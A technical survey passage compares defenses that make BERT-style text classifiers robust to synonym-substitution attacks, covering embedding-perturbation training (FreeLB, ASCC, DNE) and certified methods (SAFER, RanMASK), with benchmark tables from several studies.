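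Training on such shifts can still help against real substitutions. For a small limit, the highest loss nearby is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(X+\delta) \approx L(X) + \epsilon\,\|g\|$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the original text. Reducing the left-hand side therefore also makes the gradient smaller. Replacing word $i$, with embedding $x_i$, by a synonym with embedding $x_i'$ changes the loss by roughly $g_i \cdot (x_i' - x_i)$, which is at most $\|g_i\|\,\|x_i' - x_i\|$. A smaller gradient lowers this ceiling for every synonym, including ones the defender has never seen. None of the methods in this family needs a synonym set.

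Both approximations hold only close to the original text, and a synonym may lie outside that range. Training with very small shifts flattens the loss near the text but may leave it steep a little farther out. This suggests that larger shifts should protect better, until the shifted embeddings no longer resemble the text.

### How the methods differ

PGD-K is the plain procedure above, where PGD stands for projected gradient descent and K is the number of steps. It updates the weights using only the final shift.

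FreeLB also uses the points along the way. To find the direction for each step, the program must run a calculation backward through the whole network, which yields the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. PGD-K discards these weight gradients at every step but the last. FreeLB adds them up and changes the weights once at the end, so it reduces the average

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

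This has the same effect as training on $K$ versions of each text, from one close to the original to one near the end of the search.

Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to make models more accurate on ordinary text, and said they were setting aside its security benefits. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, by up to 15% on one standard set, but it tends to make language models more accurate on unaltered text. FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The family's accuracies on unaltered text in the 2021 benchmark mostly fit this pattern.

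Zhu and colleagues measured how much a 2,000-step search over small changes to each text's embeddings could raise the loss of a large RoBERTa model. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the median increase was 0.00061 with ordinary training and 0.00014 with FreeLB. With PGD it was 0.0128, about 20 times the increase with ordinary training. FreeLB also had the smallest increase on the two other tasks they tested. Because the searches changed embeddings and not words, the results don't show how the models would respond to real synonyms.

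TA-VAT changes where the search starts and how it limits each word. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, observed that the same word appears in many training texts, so a harmful shift found for it once may be useful again. Their method stores the latest shift for every entry in the vocabulary and starts from it the next time the word comes up, where FreeLB starts at random. It also scales the shift $\eta^i$ of each word by

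$$n^i = \frac{\|\eta^i\|}{\max_j \|\eta^j\|}$$

The word with the largest shift keeps all of it, while a word with a shift half as large keeps half of its own shift. In "the plot is dull", this would let "dull" move much more than "the". TA-VAT adds these word-level shifts to a FreeLB-style shift of the whole text. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another, accuracy on unaltered text was 74.0% with both changes and 70.0% with neither. Li and Qiu didn't run the same comparison under attack.

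*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) combines embedding shifts with two extra loss terms based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalizes the model's internal vectors for carrying information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label. For example, the model gains little by recording exactly which word of praise a favorable review uses. The second term strengthens the link between the vector for the whole text and the vectors of individual words that stay stable under attack.

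### Removing the limit on the shift

Li and colleagues created FreeLB++ by deleting the projection from FreeLB. The shift then still has a maximum size, because each step adds at most $\alpha$. Starting from zero, after $t$ steps

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \|\delta_{t-1}\| + \alpha \le \dots \le t\alpha$$

With a fixed step size, the number of steps now determines how far the search can go. To measure the limit's effect, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on AG News using PGD-K and FreeLB with different values of $\epsilon$. The table gives accuracy under attack. Undefended BERT scored 19.1% against TextFooler and 27.2% against BERT-Attack.

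| Limit $\epsilon$ | PGD-K, TextFooler | FreeLB, TextFooler | PGD-K, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% | 45.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| none | 45.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% |

The last two rows are identical because the search never reaches 1, so a limit of 1 is the same as no limit. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed between 94.9% and 95.5% throughout, so loosening the limit had little effect on it.

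FreeLB beat PGD-K by 8.7 points under TextFooler with the tightest limit, but by only 0.6 points without a limit, which is well within the margin of error for 1,000 texts. Much of the gap between the two methods in the 2021 table therefore came from their settings. Without a limit, PGD-K would have come second to FreeLB++ in that table under TextFooler on AG News.

The number of steps also affects accuracy. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD-K without a limit, while clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both. Li and colleagues suggest that too few steps leave much of the space around a text unexplored, and that too many produce embeddings unlike those of real text. FreeLB may tolerate more steps because it always trains on the nearby points too, though no one has tested this. With 30 steps, FreeLB++ scored 51.5% under TextFooler, so the extra steps presumably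 account for most of the rise from 45.8%.

Larger shifts did not help FreeLB against BERT-Attack. Its accuracy was 43.6% with the tightest limit and 42.5% with none, and the 30-step version scored 41.8%. PGD-K gained almost 14 points under the same attack, and without a limit it beat FreeLB++ by 3.5 points. So which of the two methods is better depends partly on the attack, even with the looser settings.

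Li and colleagues call a limit of 0.01 usual and cite FreeLB as an example, but Zhu and colleagues used a value that low only for a set of pronoun puzzles. For the eight other GLUE tasks, their best limits ranged from 0.15 to 0.6, with two or three steps each. FreeLB scored 31.6% in the benchmark's main table, close to the 30.5% it scored with a limit of 0.01. This suggests that the benchmark used a much tighter limit for FreeLB than Zhu and colleagues generally preferred, and that FreeLB++ partly returns to their settings, with many more steps. However, Zhu and colleagues chose their values for accuracy on unaltered text, so their work gave no reason to use 30 steps.

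The ablation left out TA-VAT and InfoBERT, whose rankings in the 2021 table may depend just as much on settings. InfoBERT scored much higher in the 2024 rerun, which supports this possibility.

### Smaller gains on other data

AG News and IMDB turned out to be favorable datasets for these defenses. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, with PGD-K and FreeLB on three datasets, including Rotten Tomatoes, which contains single sentences from film reviews, and Twitter Emotion, which sorts tweets into six emotions. The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over several training runs.

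| Dataset and attack | No defense | PGD-K | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 31.6% | 45.9% | 44.1% |
| AG News, PWWS | 42.3% | 59.6% | 58.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler | 17.8% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 20.4% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Twitter Emotion, TextFooler | 5.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Twitter Emotion, PWWS | 11.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

FreeLB gained 12.5 points on AG News under TextFooler and 1.7 on Rotten Tomatoes, where its score varied by about that much between training runs. Neither method helped on Twitter Emotion. The small improvements on Rotten Tomatoes remained when Raina and colleagues recalibrated the models before attacking them, so distorted confidence scores don't explain the gains.

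PGD-K scored at least as well as FreeLB under TextFooler on all three datasets. The AG News ablation would predict this, because Raina and colleagues effectively trained without a limit on the shift, which made their FreeLB equivalent to FreeLB++ with five steps. Their limit was 1, but they used five steps of 0.03 from a random start of size 0.05, so the shift could never exceed 0.2.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* used the same settings for PGD-K, FreeLB and TA-VAT on more tasks and models. On SST-2, which also consists of film-review sentences, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.6%. The next table shows how many points FreeLB gained or lost for each dataset and model. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SciTail, whether one sentence follows from another. BGE-M3 is a newer and larger text encoder.

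| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | +2.0 | −1.4 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | +2.7 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| MRPC | +9.2 | +0.3 | +5.6 | +0.6 |
| SciTail | +2.6 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +5.7 |

FreeLB raised accuracy under attack by 1.7 points on average, but it made the model less robust in five of the 16 cases. By the same calculation, PGD-K gained 1.4 points and TA-VAT 3.0. TA-VAT was also the most consistent, reducing robustness in only one case. Even the largest gain in the table, for BERT on MRPC, raised accuracy under attack to only 11.5%.

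For DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, FreeLB gained 1.7 points in Raina and colleagues' test and lost 1.3 in this one. A difference of that size probably reflects random variation in training or a different version of the model, and neither result is good evidence that FreeLB helps or hurts.

### Why the gains might vary

No one has tested why the method works so much better on AG News and IMDB, so the explanations below are conjectures.

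Text length fits the pattern best. The datasets with the smallest gains consist of single sentences or tweets, which are shorter than AG News items and IMDB reviews. A longer text usually gives several clues to its label, so a model that reacts less to each word can still rely on other clues. In a short review, one adjective may be the only clue. Larger shifts cannot explain the larger gains on longer texts, because the size of a shift is measured over the whole text. A shift of 0.2 spread evenly over 20 words moves each embedding by about 0.045, but over 200 words it moves each by about 0.014.

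The number of classes explains little about where FreeLB helps. It helped on AG News, which has four topics, and on IMDB, which has two sentiments, but not with six emotions or on the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which also have two sentiments. The type of task could matter more, since a sports story contains many words about sports. AG News also has far more training data, with 96,000 texts in Raina and colleagues' split compared with 8,530 for Rotten Tomatoes. Training on shortened AG News items, or on fewer of them, could separate these factors.

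The settings are another possible reason. Both follow-up studies used five steps, which was best for clean accuracy on AG News but far from the best for accuracy under attack. Neither tried FreeLB with 30 steps. Raina and colleagues varied the number of steps for a related method, which combines several embedding shifts for each text. After they corrected for the model's overconfidence, its accuracy under PWWS on Rotten Tomatoes was 23.1% with three steps, 31.1% with five and 31.2% with seven. More steps may help on short texts too, but this result comes from a different method and varied considerably between training runs.

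The limits placed on the attacker probably affect the results as well. Li and Qiu tested TA-VAT on IMDB with TextFooler in its original form, which has no cap on the number of words it changes. Accuracy under attack was 15.8%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary BERT. Clean accuracy was also higher, so the attack success rate fell only from 85.0% to 84.0%. But the attacker had to change 17.3% of the words on average, up from 6.1%, and needed almost twice as many queries.

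The 2021 benchmark capped changes at 10% of the words in an IMDB review, so an attack that needed to change more words counted as a failure. TA-VAT's 18-point gain on that benchmark and its 2-point gain in Li and Qiu's test could therefore reflect much the same improvement. The follow-up studies ran TextFooler with its default settings, which have no such cap, and this may have hidden some of the benefit. The cap can't fully explain the difference, because FreeLB still gained 12.5 points on AG News without one.

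### FreeLB on a larger language model

Researchers have since used FreeLB mainly as a baseline for newer defenses. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to LLaMA3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT's standard version. They took three steps per update and used limits in Zhu and colleagues' original range of 0.15 to 0.6. They tested it against attacks including TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and a set of simple typing errors.

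| Dataset | Task | Clean, no defense | Clean, FreeLB | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | checking facts | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| SIQA | social situations | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |
| HotpotQA | multi-step questions | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CSQA | everyday knowledge | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |

FreeLB helped greatly on two datasets and hurt on the other two. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to a mismatch between training, which moves embeddings continuously, and attacks, which swap whole words or characters. However, that mismatch exists on all four datasets, so it doesn't explain why the results differ.

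Robustness alone is also unlikely to explain the large gains. On FEVER and SIQA, FreeLB raised clean accuracy by 25 to 30 points, while its gain for BERT on GLUE was about 1 point. A difference that large suggests the FreeLB model had learned the task much better than the undefended one, which would also raise its score under attack. On HotpotQA, the undefended model did better under attack than on unaltered questions. That can't happen when an attack starts from the same questions and doesn't alter the ones the model already gets wrong, so the clean and attacked scores are probably not directly comparable. The drop on CSQA is better evidence about robustness, because FreeLB made the model better on unaltered questions and much worse on attacked ones.

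## Training over regions of synonyms

FreeLB and similar methods can shift a word's embedding in any direction, and most directions don't lead to the embedding of another word. ASCC and DNE shift it only toward the embeddings of the word's synonyms. The defender has to supply the list of synonyms, so the results depend on how well that list matches the attacker's.

### The convex hull of a word

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers each, with "clever" at (2, 1), "smart" at (4, 1) and "cunning" at (3, 4). A mixture of 50% "clever", 30% "smart" and 20% "cunning" then lies at

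$$0.5\,(2,1) + 0.3\,(4,1) + 0.2\,(3,4) = (2.8,\ 1.6)$$

The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. All the mixtures that obey this rule fill the triangle with the three words at its corners. This triangle is the convex hull of the three embeddings. For a word with synonyms $s_1, \dots, s_T$, counting the word itself, and embeddings $v(s_j)$, the hull is the set of all points

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j\, v(s_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j = 1$$

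In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue that this is the best region to train on because it is the smallest convex region that contains every synonym. In the example, a circle around "clever" that reaches "cunning" has about ten times the area of the triangle, and the smallest upright rectangle around the three words has twice the area. With hundreds of numbers per embedding, the extra space can be far larger. Training on that space makes the model ignore differences that no synonym swap would produce.

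If a classifier kept its prediction over the hulls of all the words in a text, no combination of listed swaps could fool it. ASCC and DNE search the hulls for harmful points during training and train the model on the ones they find, but they don't prove for any text that the prediction holds throughout the hulls.

### ASCC: training on the worst mixture

Dong and colleagues proposed Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), which takes four steps for each training text.

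1. Assign a free number $a_{ij}$ to each synonym $j$ of each word $i$, and turn the numbers into weights with softmax: $w_{ij} = e^{a_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{a_{ik}}$. These weights are always positive and sum to one, so the mixture can't leave the hull and the search needs no projection.
2. Replace each word's embedding with its mixture and compute the class probabilities.
3. Change the free numbers by gradient ascent, so that the probabilities move as far as possible from those for the unaltered text. Dong and colleagues used ten such steps.
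4. Update the model so that it labels the unaltered text correctly and gives similar probabilities for the harmful mixture.

Step 3 also includes a penalty on mixtures that spread their weight over many words. With $X$ for the original embeddings, $\hat{X}$ for the mixtures and $L$ for the number of words, the search maximizes

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|X)\,\|\,p(\cdot|\hat{X})\big) - \frac{\gamma}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H(w_i), \qquad H(w_i) = -\sum_{j} w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$$

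KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term. The entropy $H$ is 1.03 for weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, but only 0.11 for weights of 98%, 1% and 1%. Penalizing entropy therefore keeps the search near the corners of the hull, where the words an attacker could type are.

Dong and colleagues tested the penalty on IMDB with a convolutional network (CNN), a much smaller model than BERT. The penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy under a genetic attack, probably because the search could no longer find mixtures harmful enough to be useful for training.

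Training on mixtures also changes the embeddings of the synonyms. When the model misclassifies a text containing the mixture of "clever", "smart" and "cunning", training adjusts all three embeddings in proportion to their weights. FreeLB adjusts only the embeddings of words in the text. Dong and colleagues tested this effect by freezing the embeddings ASCC had learned and training an LSTM, a small network that reads a text word by word, on them with no other defense. It kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB, compared with 7.9% for ordinary GloVe embeddings and 79.0% for the full method. Most of the protection in these small networks therefore came from the embeddings.

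### DNE: training on random mixtures

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) starts from random mixtures of synonyms. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, draw the mixture weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random positive numbers that sum to one. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight spreads. Nearly all the weight falls on one word when $\alpha$ is close to zero, and every draw is close to the plain average of the synonyms when $\alpha$ is very large.

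DNE also trains on a wider region than ASCC does, because it draws mixtures again when it classifies a new text. If an attacker has replaced "clever" with "cunning", DNE mixes "cunning" with synonyms such as "sly", which may not be on the list for "clever". DNE therefore trains each word on the hull of its synonyms and their synonyms. Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.0 for the direct synonyms and 0.5 for the more distant ones, so the distant ones get half as much weight on average.

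During training, DNE takes three gradient steps toward higher loss from each random mixture and trains the model on every point along the way, much as FreeLB does. To classify a text, DNE runs the model on 16 mixtures drawn from the hulls of the direct synonyms and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

Zhou and colleagues removed these parts one at a time from a CNN trained on IMDB. The complete method had 75.4% accuracy under the genetic attack.

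| Part removed | Change in accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms of synonyms | −45.0 points | −0.1 |
| Gradient steps | −34.6 points | +1.6 |
| Joint updates of the synonyms' embeddings | −12.8 points | 0.0 |
| Averaging over 16 mixtures | −9.4 points | −0.4 |

The wider region mattered most. An earlier version of the work, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues' *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), reported that with $\alpha$ at 0.1 for direct synonyms, raising the relative weight of distant synonyms from 0.02 to 0.5 increased accuracy under the genetic attack from 68.2% to 76.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 84.8%.

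### The original results

Both teams reported large gains. The table shows accuracy under a genetic attack that discards replacements a language model scores as unlikely in context. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from the other. A bag-of-words model ignores word order.

| Defense | Data and model | Clean, no defense | Clean, defended | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, defended |
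|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCC | IMDB, LSTM | 88.5% | 82.5% | 1.0% | 79.0% |
| ASCC | IMDB, BERT | 92.2% | 77.5% | 16.4% | 70.2% |
| ASCC | SNLI, bag-of-words | 80.1% | 77.2% | 28.8% | 76.3% |
| DNE | IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% | 87.5% | 14.6% | 84.3% |
| DNE | AG News, LSTM | 92.2% | 92.0% | 58.4% | 91.0% |
| DNE | SNLI, BERT | 90.5% | 90.1% | 56.7% | 80.1% |

The attack lowered the DNE model's accuracy on AG News by only one point. The LSTMs' results on IMDB were similar under PWWS, at 77.1% for ASCC and 84.0% for DNE. The language model's filter weakens the genetic attack by removing about 65% of the candidate words. Without the filter, the accuracy of DNE with BERT on SNLI fell to 62.7%.

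Training BERT with ASCC raised its error rate on unaltered IMDB reviews from 7.8% to 22.5%. Dong and colleagues chose the settings for their comparisons by accuracy under attack, so a defender who cared more about accuracy on unaltered text could probably have found a better balance between the two.

In all of these tests, the defender trained on the same synonym set that the attacker used, so the attacker could only choose swaps that the defender had already prepared for. The set was also small, drawn from the eight nearest neighbors of each word, while TextFooler considers up to 50.

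In one small test, Zhou and colleagues trained CNNs and LSTMs on their usual synonyms and attacked them with TextFooler, which uses a different synonym list. DNE's average accuracy was 30.6 points higher than ordinary adversarial training's on AG News and 13.4 points higher on IMDB. They reported only these differences, not the accuracies. Both lists relied on counter-fitted embeddings, so the training mixtures probably included many of the attacker's words.

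### Separate synonym sets

In the 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues measured how much defenses had gained from using the same synonym list as the attacker. They trained BERT on AG News with ASCC, DNE and SAFER, which averages predictions over copies of a text with random synonyms swapped in. They trained each defense once with the attacker's counter-fitted list and once with the separate GloVe list. About half of the synonyms in the GloVe list were also in the attacker's.

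| Defense | List used in training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | attacker's | 93.8% | 46.6% | 55.4% |
| SAFER | separate | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% |
| DNE | attacker's | 93.4% | 44.9% | 42.2% |
| DNE | separate | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | attacker's | 91.4% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| ASCC | separate | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% |

Undefended BERT had 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler. DNE thus gained 25.8 points with the attacker's list but only 9.6 without it, so about 63% of its benefit depended on having the list. For ASCC and SAFER, the share was about 54%. These shares would probably be larger if the two lists had less in common. The overlap figure shows how many of the defender's synonyms the attacker had. Li and colleagues didn't report how many of the attacker's synonyms the training covered, which is what a defender needs to know.

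Access to the attacker's synonym list doesn't fully explain the high scores in the original papers. DNE had that list in both Zhou and colleagues' test and the benchmark, yet it classified 91.0% of AG News items correctly in the first and 44.9% in the second. The benchmark used BERT instead of an LSTM, a different attack and up to 50 candidates per word. It also averaged DNE's logits with equal weights instead of favoring confident predictions. Nobody has varied these factors separately, but the longer candidate lists are a likely cause because they give the attacker many more combinations and make each hull harder to search during training.

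None of the three defenses beat FreeLB++ under either attack, even when they used the attacker's synonym list, which FreeLB++ doesn't need. SAFER came within half a point of FreeLB++ under TextBugger.

Some of DNE's benefit doesn't depend on the list. DNE raised accuracy by 15.2 points under BERT-Attack, which uses no fixed list, compared with 9.6 points under TextFooler with the separate list. Averaging over random mixtures may account for part of this gain, since ASCC, which makes a single prediction, gained only 5.5 points under BERT-Attack.

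### Whether a defender may assume a list

Li and colleagues recommend that future tests withhold the attacker's list of synonyms, because a defender can't control which words an attacker uses. A spammer has no reason to publish a list or keep to one, and if a defense works well only against listed words, the spammer can look for others.

On the other hand, a claim of robustness needs some limit on the allowed swaps, because a useful classifier has to change its label when an attacker can replace "excellent" with "terrible". With a published list, other teams can see exactly which swaps the defender expects the model to withstand, and can check the claim. Most certified defenses need such a list to prove anything. The usual attacks also take their synonyms from public sources, such as WordNet and counter-fitted embeddings, so a defender could train on all of them.

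Chiang and Lee found, however, that most of the nearest neighbors attackers use aren't synonyms, so a hull built from them would teach the model to treat words with different meanings alike. Dong and colleagues tried an extreme version of this on IMDB by merging all words connected through chains of synonyms. The resulting model had 71.3% accuracy with or without an attack, because a swap within a group didn't change the model's output. ASCC was more accurate, at 82.5% on unaltered reviews and 79.0% under attack.

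A high score when the defense and the attack share a synonym list is therefore valid evidence of robustness to substitutions from that list. It is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who uses other synonyms, which the score with separate lists estimates better.

### Later tests of ASCC and DNE

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, compared their new defense with ASCC and DNE under the benchmark's limits on the attacker. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and a third pretrained language model, XLNet, and added a dataset of Yelp business reviews. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

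| Data and model | No defense | ASCC | DNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 27.9% | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 34.5% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| AG News, XLNet | 28.0% | 33.4% | 38.4% |
| IMDB, BERT | 2.3% | 12.4% | 23.0% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 1.0% | 13.5% | 26.9% |
| IMDB, XLNet | 2.3% | 11.1% | 33.2% |
| Yelp, BERT | 10.5% | 15.7% | 31.2% |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 20.1% | 8.6% | 64.0% |
| Yelp, XLNet | 14.0% | 24.2% | 53.0% |

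DNE beat ASCC in every row, and in all 18 comparisons under PWWS and BERT-Attack. ASCC made the model less robust in five of the 27 combinations of data, model and attack, including all three attacks on RoBERTa with Yelp reviews. DNE did so in only one, BERT on AG News under PWWS. DNE also lost less accuracy on unaltered text. On BERT, ASCC lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 to 3.8 points and DNE by 0.3 to 2.2. On RoBERTa and XLNet, DNE's clean accuracy was never more than about 0.1 points below the undefended model's.

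Raina and colleagues tested ASCC on DeBERTa, with mixed results. Their attacks included BAE, which takes replacement words from BERT, and the typo-based DeepWordBug.

| Attack | AG News, no defense | AG News, ASCC | Rotten Tomatoes, no defense | Rotten Tomatoes, ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 93.8% | 94.0% | 89.0% | 87.8% |
| TextFooler | 31.6% | 49.8% | 17.8% | 15.1% |
| PWWS | 42.3% | 54.0% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
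| BAE | 78.5% | 83.2% | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 46.2% | 58.7% | 20.1% | 26.8% |

ASCC raised accuracy under TextFooler by 18.2 points on AG News but lowered it by 2.7 points on Rotten Tomatoes. The drop could be due to chance, since ASCC's score on Rotten Tomatoes varied by about 2 points between training runs, but ASCC clearly did not improve accuracy there. On Twitter Emotion, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 5.8% to 4.6%. Recalibrating the model's confidence before the attack barely changed ASCC's scores on Rotten Tomatoes, unlike those of a variant trained with normalized gradients.

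PGD-K, which needs no synonym list, followed the same pattern in Raina and colleagues' tests. On AG News, ASCC was 3.9 points ahead of it under TextFooler and 5.5 points behind under PWWS. Under DeepWordBug, which introduces typos that a synonym list doesn't contain, the two were within 2 points of each other on both AG News and Rotten Tomatoes. Much of ASCC's benefit in these tests therefore probably came from making the model less sensitive to embedding changes in general, which PGD-K does without a list.

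## Certified defenses: randomized smoothing and output bounds

ASCC and DNE train a classifier on harmful mixtures of synonyms, but they can't rule out a harmful swap that their search missed. A certified defense can. For a text $X$ with correct label $y$, the defender fixes a set $S(X)$ of altered versions and proves that the classifier $f$ satisfies

$$f(X') = y \quad \text{for every } X' \in S(X)$$

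No attack confined to this set can succeed, regardless of its search method or number of queries. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the defender has such a proof.

Word substitutions can produce far too many versions of a text to check one by one, so certified defenses use two other methods. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the text and calculates how far an attacker could shift the result. Output-bound methods track the range of possible embeddings through the network to bound the logits.

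A proof covers only the set that the defender chose, so a certificate for listed synonyms doesn't cover unlisted words or typos.

### SAFER: random synonyms

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, produced the first practically useful certificates for BERT. Their method keeps two lists for each word $x$. The synonym set $S_x$ holds the replacements that the attacker may use. The perturbation set $P_x$ holds the words from which the defender draws random replacements. To classify a text $X$, SAFER makes many copies, replaces each word in each copy with a random member of its perturbation set, and runs the classifier on all of them. The share of copies that receive label $c$ is

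$$g(X, c) = \Pr_{Z \sim \Pi_X}\big(f(Z) = c\big)$$

where $\Pi_X$ is the distribution of random copies of $X$. The smoothed classifier predicts the label with the largest share.

Suppose an attacker replaces "clever" with "smart", each word has a perturbation set of 100 words, and the two sets share 90 words. A random draw from either set has a 0.9 probability of being a shared word, and each shared word is equally likely to be drawn from either set. So the defender can pair copies of the original text with copies of the altered text so that 90% of the pairs are identical and therefore get the same label. In the worst case, the remaining 10% all change from the correct label to the same wrong one.

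The smallest overlap between a word's perturbation set and that of any of its synonyms is

$$q_x = \min_{x' \in S_x} \frac{|P_x \cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}$$

If the attacker may change $R$ words, the share of identical pairs is at least the product of the $R$ smallest overlaps in the text. No label's share can then move by more than

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_{x_{i_j}}$$

The prediction is safe if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than $2q_X$, since the attacker can lower the correct label's share by at most $q_X$ and raise the runner-up's by at most $q_X$. The next table shows the calculation for a text with an overlap of 0.9 for every word, where 80% of the copies get the correct label and 20% a wrong one.

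| Words changed | Identical pairs, at least | Correct label, at least | Wrong label, at most | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.300 | yes |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.610 | 0.390 | yes |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.529 | 0.471 | yes |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.456 | 0.544 | no |

The last row doesn't mean that an attack with four swaps exists. Ye and colleagues proved that nobody can improve these limits from the shares and overlaps alone, because some classifier with the same shares would reach them. A real classifier may be much more stable than these limits show.

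In their experiments, Ye and colleagues allowed the attacker to replace every word that had a synonym. Overlaps of 0.9 would then rule out a certificate for almost any review, but the method can give synonyms identical perturbation sets, which have an overlap of exactly 1. It links words through chains of synonyms, and if a linked group has 100 words or fewer, every word in it gets the whole group as its perturbation set. Swapping one member for another then has no effect on the random copies. Only larger groups, where each word gets its 100 nearest members, have overlaps below 1.

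The maximum size of the perturbation sets controls the balance between certified and clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues measured both for a CNN on IMDB.

| Maximum size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

When random replacements are drawn from sets of 1,000 words, an attacker can do little further harm, but the replacements themselves destroy much of the text's meaning. Dong and colleagues tried merging all linked synonyms, which failed in the same way.

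Ye and colleagues' defense, SAFER, certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT, while ordinary BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly. SAFER certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews, but that was more than the 14.00% and 12.36% certified by two earlier defenses based on output bounds.

All of these figures assume that the attacker's replacements are on the defender's list. That list was fairly strict, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between synonyms, while TextFooler's minimum in Morris and colleagues' comparison was 0.5.

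### RanMASK: hidden words

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe RanMASK, a defense that needs no synonym list. The defender makes copies of the input text, blanks out random words in each, and takes a majority vote over the copies' labels. BERT is well suited to this because it was pretrained on English text by filling in blanks, and the defender also fine-tunes it on texts with blanks.

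If an attacker changes a few words and a copy happens to hide all of them, that copy is identical to one made from the original text. For a text of $h$ words, of which $k$ stay visible, the probability that all $d$ changed words are hidden is

$$\frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose the visible words, and the numerator counts those that avoid the changed ones. An average AG News item has 44 words. If four stay visible, the probability that four changed words are all hidden is $91{,}390/135{,}751$, or 0.67. If 42 stay visible, the probability that a single changed word is hidden is $2/44$, or 0.045, so light masking can't support a certificate, however accurate the classifier is.

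Let $\Delta$ be the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word, and $p_c(X)$ the share of copies of the original text with the correct label $c$. The certificate requires

$$p_c(X) - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of correct labels among the copies of the original text that show at least one of the positions the attacker will change. The attack can't remove a correct vote from a copy that was already mislabeled, so only this share is at risk. Zeng and colleagues added this factor to tighten the bound from an earlier method for images, which in effect used $\beta = 1$.

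Suppose 80% of the copies get the correct label, as in the SAFER example, and four of 44 words stay visible. With $\beta = 1$, the correct label keeps at least $0.8 - 0.254 = 0.546$ of the vote after three words are changed, but the bound falls below half, to 0.473, after four. With $\beta = 0.8$, the bound after four changes is 0.539, so the certificate covers four changed words instead of three.

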